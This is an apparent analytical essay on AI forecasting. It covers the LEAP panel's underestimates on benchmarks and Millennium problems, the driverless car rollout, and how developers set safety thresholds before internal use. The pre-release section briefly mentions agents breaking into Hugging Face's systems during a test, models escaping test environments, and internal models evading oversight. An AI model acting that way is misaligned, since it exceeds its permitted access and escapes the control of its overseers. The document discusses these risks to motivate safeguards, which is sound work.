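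Most of the inside knowledge that survives these steps is lost when the organisers take a median. Suppose 8% of panellists know that a laboratory has doubled a score and all give very high forecasts, while nobody else knows. The panel's median moves only to the 54th percentile of the uninformed answers. With the extra weight for laboratory staff, it moves to about the 60th. A median limits the effect of a few extreme answers, whether or not they rest on evidence.

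The spread of answers preserves more information than the median. The organisers fit a distribution to each person's three values, pool the distributions, and divide the total variance into forecasters' average individual uncertainty and the disagreement between forecasters. Across all such questions, individual uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variance and disagreement for 51%. On FrontierMath, for example, the median expert predicted a score of 75% by 2030, but 23% of the experts had a median of at least 90%. For early warning, the upper quarter of the answers is worth reading as well as the middle.

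Answers to one of LEAP's broadest questions are easy to misinterpret. Panellists were asked what share of the panel would call progress slow, moderate or rapid in 2030. The organisers reported the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as a 23% chance that the world would be closest to the rapid scenario. But a panellist who was certain that exactly 23% of colleagues would choose "rapid" could have given the same number.

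The scenario descriptions are generous to research results, since a capability counts if a system exists that has it cheaply and reliably, whether or not anyone uses it. Yet the slow scenario, which describes the end of 2030, is quite demanding in places. It includes robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, and *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that a Metaculus forecast for a roughly comparable robot was mid-2032. Other parts of the slow scenario are already out of date, such as AI systems rarely producing new and workable solutions to difficult problems, which stopped being true of mathematics in 2026. The average expert had given the slow scenario a 28% probability.

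### Two benchmark forecasts

In LEAP's fourth survey, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, experts forecast the highest score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) had introduced the benchmark, with the help of contest medallists, to test reports that language models now outperformed the best human programmers. The median expert expected the highest score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

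Timing may explain part of the panel's error. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 nine days before the survey closed, after business customers had tested it for several weeks. When some panellists answered in late November, those customers were probably already using a model that would beat the panellists' forecasts for 2026. But a release lag of a few weeks cannot explain why they expected the same score to take until 2030.

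The score is less impressive than it looks. According to a reader's comment on the institute's post, the set had only 15 problems. When the survey began, the four best models had each solved one, and between them they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. Each problem counts for almost seven percentage points, so the median forecast of 14% amounted to about two problems. A model that could solve 14% of such problems in the long run would get five or more out of 15 right about one time in twenty. Luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but it may have helped, and it helps more when a question records the highest score of any model. The institute says the question will settle at 33% or more even if later models do worse on newer problems.

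The second case is the 80% time horizon. While the survey was still open, METR's measurement of the early Mythos Preview came close to the experts' year-end forecast of 3.4 hours and exceeded the public's forecast of 3 hours. The superforecasters had predicted 3.5 hours.

This time, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview 13 days before the panel's survey opened, so anyone who followed the subject knew that METR's list was missing the best model. Published results alone were enough to correct the baseline, as the online guess of 2.5 to 4 hours showed.

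The experts also expected slower growth than METR's recent trend. Growth from the baseline of 1.5 hours to 3.4 in the 255 days between the survey's opening and the end of December implies a doubling time of about 216 days. METR's longest trend for the 50% time horizon has a doubling time of 196 days, and its trend since 2023 has one of 131. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when a model would manage eight-hour tasks with an 80% success rate, and the median expert answered 2030. Together with the experts' forecast for 2026, this implies a doubling time of around three years. The superforecasters' answers, 3.5 hours in 2026 and eight hours in 2028, imply about 20 months. The experts' medians imply a slowdown for the group, but they come from separate questions, so no individual panellist necessarily expected one.

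### The Millennium Prize question

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven famous unsolved problems and offered $1 million for solving each. Explaining the choice, the mathematician Alain Connes called the problems "totally inaccessible to computers", according to Mint's *AI’s mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory*. LEAP's second survey, which ran from 18 August to 15 September 2025, asked for the probability that AI would solve or substantially assist in solving one of them. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' medians as 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The experts disagreed widely about 2030, with a quarter giving at least 50% and another quarter giving 10% or less.

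AI then solved two of the problems in 2026: Navier–Stokes in September and the Riemann hypothesis in November, the latter in Levent Alpöge's work with Claude. Specialists were as surprised as the panel. Brian Conrey, a leading expert on the Riemann hypothesis, told AFP that he "really did not see this coming at all", according to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*.

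Under the AI Impacts definition, solving a Millennium problem had become feasible even earlier. OpenAI had its Navier–Stokes result on 5 September 2026, so in early September 2025 one of the best resourced laboratories could do it within a year. LEAP's panellists were filling in their forms that month. The median expert gave the event a 10% chance by the end of 2027, though under that definition it had already happened.

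LEAP's resolution criteria are much stricter, and a computer-checked proof does not satisfy them. They require "credible reports" from the Clay Mathematics Institute that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one and testify to substantial help from AI. In the second case, a majority of five mathematicians who specialise in the field must agree that the AI's part was original and important and "likely could not have been produced without the AI". Without such a report from the Institute, the answer is No.

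People could disagree about what counts as a report. The Clay Mathematics Institute will not consider a proposed solution until a qualifying outlet has published it, at least two years have passed since then, and mathematicians around the world generally accept it. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, assumed that these rules applied to the question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains that a Yes for 2027 would need a solution to be published before the end of 2025 and approved as soon as the two years were up. He forecast 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The last two are well above the experts' medians.

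On Mayland's reading, the 2027 question had become impossible to win before either proof existed. The 2030 question is still open, but it requires a proof to be published by the end of 2028 and the institute to decide promptly. The institute's only precedent is discouraging, because it awarded the prize for the Poincaré conjecture more than seven years after the solution. The waiting period for the Riemann hypothesis has not started. Alpöge has released the proof in Lean but has yet to write up the full argument, which he expects to be extremely long.

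The criteria do not mention the prize, however. If the Clay Institute simply stated that somebody had solved the problem, the Forecasting Research Institute could reasonably settle the question as Yes at once. According to International Business Times, Martin Bridson, the Clay Institute's president, has called Alpöge's work "an announcement of historic significance", which is praise but does not say that the problem is solved. According to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, he told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided what to do.

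Both results would probably pass the test of substantial help. OpenAI's agents produced the Navier–Stokes solution themselves, so that case may not need the five mathematicians. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge says Claude often "outpaced" him, and Conrey doubts that any human was about to find the proof. But International Business Times mentions a rival human proof that appeared the same day. If that proof held up, the five mathematicians would find it harder to agree that nobody could have proved the hypothesis without AI.

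The experts' 10% for 2027 looks too low for what AI could do and too high for what the Clay Institute would certify in time. Nobody can recover a forecast of capability from it, because the panellists did not all answer the same question. Some of those who gave low probabilities wrote that the two-year rule made 2027 and even 2030 almost impossible whatever AI achieved. Others ignored the rule and argued about the mathematics. If the organisers had accepted a certified formal proof of the official statement, every panellist would have had to forecast the mathematics, and the question would have resolved Yes in 2026.

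### Why the forecasts were low

An out-of-date baseline explains much of the error in the experts' time horizon forecast. They expected the time horizon to grow by a factor of about 2.3 between April and December. If they had applied that factor to the newer baseline of 3.1 hours, they would have forecast 7 hours. If they had kept the old baseline but used METR's trend since 2023, they would have forecast 5.8 hours. The 7-hour figure is too high if Mythos Preview was a one-time jump that had already used up part of the year's progress, but it suggests that the starting point mattered at least as much as the pace. Baselines don't explain the Olympiad and Millennium forecasts, because panellists had no score to start from.

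Secrecy explains less of the panel's answer to the Millennium question than one might expect, because the panel gave it about a year before OpenAI trained the model that solved Navier–Stokes. Even people inside the company had only days of warning. Willison quotes OpenAI's account, which gives a "step change" in the model's performance as one reason for trying the problems at all.

Anthropic's experience was similar. In August 2026, *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* reported that an unreleased Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but had improved a long-standing bound on how many zeros of the zeta function obey it. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the problem was no closer to a solution than it had been a week before. Someone with full access to Anthropic's laboratory that month,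 three months before the proof, would have seen a failed attempt and an encouraging side result.

If ignorance of internal work were the main cause, forecasters in the industry should also have expected faster progress than everyone else. LEAP's organisers found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in industry, and these were rarely statistically significant. This is fairly weak evidence, since only 20 of the 76 industry panellists worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and some of them may have known little about their employer's newest model. But it is consistent with Shlegeris's estimate that inside information gives a lead of a few months, which is much less than the panel's five-year error on LiveCodeBench Pro.

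Distrust of companies clearly played some part. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that his company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem and might do so within a year or a year and a half. Panellists with high forecasts often cited this as strong evidence. Those with low forecasts mostly left it out or dismissed it, and one of them preferred the opinion of the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from making any serious contribution to the problems. Hassabis was wrong about which company would solve one first, and his date was about two months too early, but his forecast was a much better guide than the panel's median.

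Distrust had been sensible, though. Panellists pointed to Elon Musk's many missed dates for self-driving cars and to a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive about how soon AI would write 90% of code. Mayland said his Millennium forecast depended most on how far he believed Hassabis. He had expected other panellists to give Hassabis's statement more weight, and could not tell whether they had disbelieved it, never seen it, or thought the Clay Institute's rules mattered more.

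Panellists seem to have been much readier to believe results that companies had already announced than these promises about the future. Those who gave low probabilities on the Millennium question did not deny that AI had won Olympiad gold a month or two earlier, but they thought it was the wrong kind of evidence. One mathematician wrote that Olympiad problems are meant for gifted school students who have an afternoon and can use known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. The mistake was to assume that a system that could solve Olympiad problems was still far from solving a Millennium problem, and a forecaster can make that mistake while believing every company's announcements.

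The remaining explanation for the underestimates of AI is general caution. The 2022 tournament results rule out caution about all new technology, because the same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Their median forecasts for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity were $4.50 a kilogram among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts, but the actual cost was $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

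A narrower kind of caution is a better explanation. Superforecasters earned the title mostly on geopolitical questions, where the dramatic event usually fails to happen and low probabilities score well. A habit of giving low probabilities would explain the 2.3% for Olympiad gold. That habit may be weakening. When LEAP repeated a question about AI's impact by 2040 after nine months, the superforecasters' average had risen by 0.39 and the experts' by 0.20. Each whole step on the scale separates, for example, a technology of the decade from a technology of the century. By spring 2026 the superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks two years sooner than the experts did. Forecasts also aren't always too low. In the 2025 survey that Epoch AI analysed, most respondents expected human-level AI by 2040, and the median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were largely accurate.

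The published medians don't show how much each cause contributed, because an old baseline, disbelief in an announcement and an expected slowdown would all lower a forecast. An organiser could find out by giving random halves of a panel different baseline values. It would be easier to ask panellists what the best model in any laboratory would score today, as well as what the best will score at the deadline. Panellists who put the best time horizon in April 2026 at 1.5 hours would have been working from an old list. Those who put it at 3 hours and still forecast 3.4 hours for December would have been predicting that progress was about to stall.

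## Forecasting by deployment milestones

LEAP's experts underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks, but they seem to have overestimated how quickly driverless cars would spread. In the summer of 2025, the median expert predicted that driverless cars would provide 7% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027. In late 2026, the share was below 1%. A benchmark score depends mostly on what a laboratory can build, while the share of rides also depends on permits, factories, prices and passengers, so forecasting it requires predicting the behaviour of many people outside AI.

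### A definition that requires a product

The Forecasting Research Institute counts a system as artificial general intelligence (AGI) only if it is "commercially available" and outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times their cost. The comparison is with professionals in 2025, so the standard does not rise if people later get better at their jobs by using AI.

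The model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem would not have met this definition in September 2026, even if it could have done every office job, because nobody outside OpenAI could buy it. The larger run of the o3 preview on ARC-AGI would have been too expensive, at thousands of dollars per puzzle for puzzles that most people find easy. Claude Mythos Preview is harder to classify because the definition does not specify whether a restricted release counts as commercial.

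Safeguards could also disqualify a system. Testing computer networks for weaknesses is a non-physical occupation, and a model like Fable 5, which refuses such work for ordinary customers, would fail at that occupation even if it had the skills. A strict reader could deny that AGI existed as long as developers kept selling models with such restrictions.

LEAP asks when more than half of its panellists will agree that AGI exists, rather than when a system will pass a test. In spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80% probability that this would happen before 2100. If it did, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Someone who held all of these views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%, and would reach an even chance only in about 2057. The superforecasters' median date was 2047. These dates don't show when a laboratory will first have such a system,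 because panellists also had to allow for its release and price.

### What has to happen before a measure moves

Researchers measure AI use during working hours mostly by surveying employees. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert predicted that generative AI would assist with 18% of all US working hours by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public predicted 10%. Panellists saw a baseline of 2% for September 2024, from a national survey. A revised version of the survey research gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6% for November 2024, with a midpoint of 4.1%.

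That revision changes the growth rate the forecast implies. Going from 2% to 18% is ninefold growth, with a doubling time of about two years, but starting from 4.1% raises the doubling time to nearly three years. A panellist who wanted to predict ninefold growth would have written 37% if given the newer baseline.

The number of human hours AI assists with has other weaknesses as a measure of its importance. An agent that works alone overnight on a job that used to take an employee a week may assist with very few human hours. People are also poor judges of what AI does for them. Quartz (2026) describes a METR trial in which software developers believed AI had made them 20% faster when they had taken 19% longer. That trial concerned speed, but it is a reason to be careful with any survey that relies on memory.

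Employment changes later still, because employers first have to reorganise the work and then decide to hire fewer people. LEAP asked how the number of jobs in white-collar, blue-collar and service occupations would change by the start of 2028 and of 2031. In the year to May 2024, jobs grew by 1.6% in the white-collar group, which includes lawyers and software developers, by 2.7% in the blue-collar group and by 0.4% in the service group. If AI had removed 1% of white-collar jobs that year, the total would still have risen, and nobody could have detected the loss from that figure alone.

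Of these milestones, drug sales lag furthest behind research. A drug takes 10.5 years on average to get from its first human trial to approval, so a molecule that AI designs in late 2026 would typically reach patients around 2037. LEAP asked experts what share of the revenue from recently approved US drugs would come from drugs that AI had helped to discover. The top quarter expected these drugs to earn most of that revenue in 2040, while the bottom quarter expected less than 10%.

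Such a long lag makes the near-term forecast easier. Any drug that counts in 2027 or 2030 is almost certainly in trials already, and companies announce their trials. LEAP's background page cited 67 AI-discovered molecules in trials at the end of 2023. A forecaster can count the candidates and apply the usual failure rates without knowing what AI laboratories will invent next.

### Driverless cars, 2004 to 2026

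In 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered a prize for a robot vehicle that could cross about 150 miles of desert. The best entry covered about seven. A year later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and in 2007 six completed a course through a mock town with moving traffic. A forecaster watching in 2007 could have inferred that a computer could drive in traffic under controlled conditions, but not how often such a car would make a dangerous mistake over millions of ordinary miles, which a taxi company needs to know.

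By 2017 Google had been working on driverless cars for eight years, but the public could not yet pay for a ride without a driver. Analysts still made bold forecasts. METRO Magazine's *25% of miles driven in U.S. could be in shared self-driving e-cars* (2017) reported a prediction for 2030. A month later Electric Cars Report (2017) covered a forecast by the research group RethinkX that shared self-driving electric cars would make up 60% of US vehicles by 2030, and that the number of passenger vehicles would fall from 247 million to 44 million. RethinkX argued that once regulators approved the technology, rides would become so cheap that people would stop owning cars. The economics may yet prove sound, but the demonstrations of the time could not show when the cars would be ready or how quickly anyone could build a fleet.

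Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, began charging for rides near Phoenix in December 2018, mostly with an employee behind the wheel. In October 2020 it opened rides there to the general public with nobody in the driver's seat. Forecasters then knew that the product existed, but not how fast it would grow, because one service area gave them little evidence of how long the next ten would take.

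Companies can charge for robotaxi rides that a human still supervises. S&P Global Mobility (2025), a car industry research firm, noted that Tesla was charging passengers in Austin while a safety monitor rode along. LEAP's question avoids this problem by counting only vehicles at Level 4 or above on the industry's scale of automation. A Level 4 car needs no human intervention while it is driving itself, though it may drive itself only in certain places or conditions.

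In September 2023, S&P Global Mobility forecast that autonomous vehicles would not be in widespread use for at least a decade. Waymo's paid rides then grew from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*. The forecast has held up so far because Waymo's share of the market is still small, even after tenfold growth.

LEAP's organisers estimated the national share for their panel by dividing Waymo's 36,000 rides a day by about 13.6 million ride-hailing trips a day, which gives 0.27%. They labelled this the late 2024 figure, although the Waymo count came from April 2025. Waymo's weekly rides had grown fivefold in the 11 months to April 2025, from 50,000 to 250,000. At that pace, Waymo alone would have reached 7% of trips in early 2027, so the experts' forecast was close to a simple extrapolation. But rides only doubled over the next 11 months, and at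 that pace Waymo would reach 7% in 2029.

Banks made similar forecasts. Goldman Sachs expected about 35,000 robotaxis to hold roughly 8% of the US market in 2030. *Google's Waymo seen capturing 10% of U.S. rideshare trips by 2030* reports a Wells Fargo forecast for Waymo alone. That forecast assumed that 30% of Waymo's rides would be trips people would not otherwise have taken by ride-hailing. The last column of the table is based on a constant total of 13.6 million trips a day.

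| Forecaster | Share in 2027 | Share in 2030 | Driverless rides a week needed in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP's experts | 7% | 20% | 19 million |
| Members of the public | 5% | 12% | 11.4 million |
| Wells Fargo, Waymo only | 3.5% | 10% | 9.5 million |
| LEAP's superforecasters | 2% | 8% | 7.6 million |

In November 2026 Waymo was still reporting "over half a million" rides a week, or a little over 0.5% of US trips based on LEAP's total. The forecasting company FutureSearch thinks the true number is between 550,000 and 700,000, or 0.6% to 0.7% of trips. Even the superforecasters' forecast of 2% would require 1.9 million rides a week in 2027. Waymo's target for the end of 2026 was one million, and FutureSearch gives it less than a 10% chance of reporting that many in early 2027.

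The number of cars makes the experts' 2027 forecast look worse. Waymo's recall notices in November covered 4,488 vehicles. If those vehicles provide 600,000 rides a week, each provides about 134, and a 7% share would require about 50,000 cars. No advance in driving software could produce that many cars in a year. As with drugs in trials, a forecaster can observe the supply directly and use it to cap a short-term forecast.

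A forecaster who predicted after every milestone from 2005 to 2023 that driverless cars would still carry almost nobody three years later would have been right every time about the country as a whole, but would have missed their growth in a few cities. Știrile ProTV's *Robotaxiurile încep să muște serios din piața Uber* cites estimates by YipitData, a market research company, that in June 2026 Waymo took 15% of ride-hailing spending in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16% in Phoenix. These figures cover only rides that start and end inside Waymo's service areas. Waymo's market share that year could correctly be given as 15% or 0.5%, depending on how it is measured, so a resolution rule has to specify which one it means.

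Robotaxis may already be affecting drivers in those cities. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) describes data showing that Los Angeles drivers have worked and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. Gad Allon, who studies gig work at the Wharton business school, told Business Insider that a 15% share was a serious shock, but that it did not look like one because drivers work fewer hours or stop logging in instead of losing a job. Researchers cautioned that earlier earnings data could not prove robotaxis were responsible. LEAP's employment question would not capture the change because its sample occupations do not include driving.

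### Price, law and company strategy

Deployment milestones are much harder to fake than benchmark scores. A developer can run a test many times and announce the best result, but Waymo had to complete every one of the 1.5 million rides it reported for September 2026. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, takes that figure from data that the company must give California's regulator. It was a record, and 50% more than a year earlier.

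Companies can still choose what to publish where no regulator requires a count. Waymo announced 500,000 weekly rides in March 2026 and gave no higher figure in the next eight months, although its fleet and mileage grew. Mileage would have been a misleading substitute for rides, because in California Waymo drove 18% more miles in the third quarter than in the second but provided 3% fewer rides, and nearly half of the third-quarter miles had no passenger aboard.

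Revenue can also mislead in the other direction. Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026) reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo had sales of $372 million in the third quarter, only 8% more than a year before. The division also sells internet connections, so the total can hide growth in rides. Hong (2026) calculates in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* that the division lost $2.05 billion, or about $5.50 for each dollar of sales. Investors had agreed on the $126 billion valuation in February because of what they expected Waymo to become, so it was already a forecast.

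Falling prices also make revenue milestones a less reliable measure of adoption. If a company halves its price and customers use 80% more of its product, its revenue falls by 10%. Forecasters who want to know how much people use AI should ask about usage rather than revenue.

Regulators can change these measures within days. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the state barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November 2026, and that the company then restricted freeway driving in its other markets too. During an earlier freeway pause that summer, California rides in July and August were about 9% below their June level. The ban also gave forecasters evidence about the technology's capability, because the cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones. A demonstration on a well-chosen route would not have shown this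 problem.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on three speeds

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a distinction that fits the driverless car well. They separate the invention of a method, the innovation that turns it into a useful product, and the diffusion of that product through society. A review in Jotwell, a journal that discusses legal scholarship, gives an example in which building a better language model is invention, using it to power a legal research tool is innovation, and persuading many law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion.

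In slides for a talk, Narayanan argues that each stage has its own speed limit. People change their habits slowly. When 40% of US adults were using generative AI, it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Organisations also change slowly, as when factories switched to electricity and had to rearrange production around the new motors. Slow adoption then holds back innovation, because developers have learned most of what they can from the internet and now need to see how their systems fail in use. Narayanan gives the example of self-driving, which took decades.

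If this is right, a laboratory demonstration should barely change a forecast of what AI will do to the economy within three years. Narayanan and Kapoor write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that benefits and risks are "realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed", so society has time to influence the outcome even if capabilities improve quickly.

The argument has limits that its own authors set. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, notes that they present slow change as the median outcome. It adds that they do not apply their account of how people and AI will divide work to superintelligent AI, an idea they consider incoherent as usually described. The argument is therefore less useful to a forecaster who finds the idea coherent.

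### Fast adoption, and effects without a product

Driverless cars are close to the slowest technologies to deploy, because they need expensive hardware and local permission, and their mistakes can kill people. Language models reach people through phones and computers they already own. By October 2026 Google's Gemini app had a billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Programmers adopted AI quickly too. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written code in the work of about 160,000 developers, and estimated that AI was writing 29% of new Python functions in the United States.

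Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, which covers the same study, reports that despite wide use, AI had raised programmers' productivity by only 3.6% by the end of 2024. Less experienced programmers used AI for more of their code but hardly benefited. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of near-term effects, though the figure predates the coding agents of 2025 and 2026.

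Capabilities that matter before anybody sells them are a bigger problem for the argument. The ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis would be one example. A model that finds a flaw in a common operating system can protect or endanger millions of people who will never have access to the model. Laboratories also use AI in their own research, which can help them build the next model sooner without adding any customers.

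Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a laboratory using its own model has deployed it. That would preserve the principle, but "deployed" would no longer mean "on sale", and a milestone that requires commercial availability would still miss the effects of internal use. The disagreement is then about how many people have to change what they do before a capability matters. One attacker can exploit a software flaw, or one engineer can fix it, while a taxi service needs regulators, car factories and millions of willing passengers. A deployment milestone is likely to come too late to warn of research results that matter as soon as one person acts on them.

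### More code, but few more finished products

Software development shows what can happen between a large gain on a task and a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined records of more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub with data on when they used AI, and compared developers who adopted a tool with similar developers who had not. Autocomplete, which suggests the next few lines, raised commits (saved changes to a program) by 40%. With interactive agents added, the total gain was 140%, and with autonomous agents it was 180%.

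The gains shrank at each step towards a finished product, and the number of software releases rose by only about 30%. On four large app marketplaces, the researchers found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use. A forecaster who correctly predicted a very large increase in code could therefore have been badly wrong about how much new software people would use.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shortfall to steps that still depend on people. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number describes how easily one input can replace another, and 0.25 is low. A simple formula with that elasticity is

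Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where Y is output, A is the work that AI does and H is the human work of deciding, reviewing and releasing. All three start at 1, and the equal weights are only for illustration. If A rises by 180% and H stays the same, output rises by 24%. If A became infinite, output would still rise by only 26%. On these assumptions, making AI write code even faster would achieve almost nothing until it also took over some of the human work, or people got through that work faster.

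The study covers public code and app stores, so it misses the software that companies write for themselves, which is a large share of the industry. Quartz points out that delay may also explain some of the gap between commits and releases. Autonomous agents became widely available only in mid-2025, and code often ships weeks or months after someone writes it. If delay is the main cause, releases should start to catch up with commits during 2027. If human review and release are the main cause, the gap should widen as agents write more code, unless agents learn to do those steps too.

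## Forecasts that trigger precautions before release

A developer that waits for a product launch before protecting a model may already have run it unprotected for months. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, and Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before any partner did. Before any customer has access, a thief can copy a model, an agent can escape its test environment, and the model can speed up work on its successor. A forecast used to decide on safeguards therefore has to include internal models, and first internal use is usually a better deadline for those safeguards than public release.

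### Working back from a threshold

The procedure starts with a capability threshold, a level of ability that would call for stronger safeguards. The developer estimates when one of its models will cross the threshold and how long the safeguards will take to build, adds a margin for error, and starts building early enough to finish before the model crosses it.

Suppose a developer estimates a 10% chance that a model will cross the threshold within four months and a 50% chance within twelve, and that the safeguards take six months to build. If it plans around the median, it will start work in six months and finish in twelve, when there is a 50% chance that a model has already crossed. If it will accept only a 10% chance of being late, it should have started two months ago, so it can now only start immediately and delay the next model or restrict its use. This decision depends most on the early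 tail of the forecast, which a published median leaves out.

### Duties in the EU and California

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show compliance with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to define tiers of model capability for each large-scale risk, including at least one tier the model has not reached. They must estimate when they reasonably foresee having a model above the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on surveys and on forecasts made jointly with other companies. Signatories must also give their reasons, assumptions and uncertainties.

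The chapter also requires a safety margin that allows for weak testing and for improvements after the test. If a signatory can foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable, it must act before it continues developing or using the model. But the AI Act's duties apply to companies that put models on the European market, so a company's duties for a model it never sells are less clear. The estimates go to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

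California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers internal use more directly. It requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the company sets capability thresholds, how it reviews safeguards before releasing a model or using one extensively itself, and how it handles the risk that an internal model evades oversight. The law doesn't require a forecast of when a model will cross a threshold. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, the company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are exempt from public records requests.

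### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) has two capability levels. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. A company reaches the Critical level for AI self-improvement if it has an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists, or if it produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI describes the faster pace as a lagging indicator, and a company that relied on it alone would learn of the change months late.

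OpenAI has also taken precautions based on a forecast. In June 2025 it announced that it expected its coming models to reach the High level in biology. A month later it applied the safeguards for that level to ChatGPT Agent, although it had no definitive evidence that the system had reached it.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) sets alert thresholds below its critical capability levels, leaving a margin so that tests should flag a model before it reaches a critical level. For models that could speed up AI research, the company reviews the safety case before large-scale internal use as well as before release. The alert thresholds work if Google DeepMind tests often enough. If progress becomes twice as fast and the testing schedule stays the same, a model can gain twice as much ability between tests, and the old margin may be too small.

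### Which test should raise the alarm

To choose a threshold, a developer must also forecast how likely the dangerous outcome is once a model passes a given test. In a 2025 pilot, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters questions of this kind.

Participants estimated the chance that AI progress would accelerate threefold, meaning that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Effective compute combines growth in computing power with savings from better algorithms. If a later model uses twice the computing power, and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

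The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When participants supposed that AI systems had beaten human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, the medians became 20.5% and 18%, so almost all of the convergence came from the superforecasters. There were only eight experts, so one or two changed answers could have moved their median by several points. Still, the result suggests that a month-long research test would be an informative trigger for people who start out sceptical. A high score on the day-long tasks of RE-Bench would have changed few minds, because many participants already expected AI to pass that benchmark by 2027.

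The two groups disagreed far more about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID and a doubling of the world's energy use within a year. For every event, the superforecasters' median estimate was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but a gap remained. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on that. A panel like this could agree on when to sound an alarm but disagree about how much to spend on the response.

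### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Anthropic adopted a threshold of this kind for its own research. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's policy on catastrophic risk previously defined capability levels and the safeguards each required, and included a commitment to pause. One of those levels covered AI that produced, or was projected to produce, two years' worth of growth in effective compute within one year.

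Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has had a revised threshold since July 2026. Cotra (2026) summarises the threshold's two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. Second, it must be plausible that the cause is AI doing the research rather than extra computing power or some other input.

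Doubling overall progress requires a much larger speed-up in research labour. If growth from computing power (c) stays the same, growth from better algorithms (a) has to rise by a factor of 2 + c/a for the total to double. When c is between half of a and equal to it, that factor is 2.5 to 3. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so the speed-up in labour has to be roughly the square of the speed-up in algorithms. Allowing for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration, she puts this at four to nine times, then raises it to around ten because new ideas get harder to find. By this estimate, a company that waited until it had observed a doubling would already have researchers working about ten times as fast as before, which is a good reason for a threshold that also counts expected acceleration.

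Anthropic's position changed within three months, as Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), and Zvi's account show.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Position on the speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | Significant, but less than twofold |
| August | Private version of the same report | Central estimate just below 2, with more than 2 "plausible" |
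| Late September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
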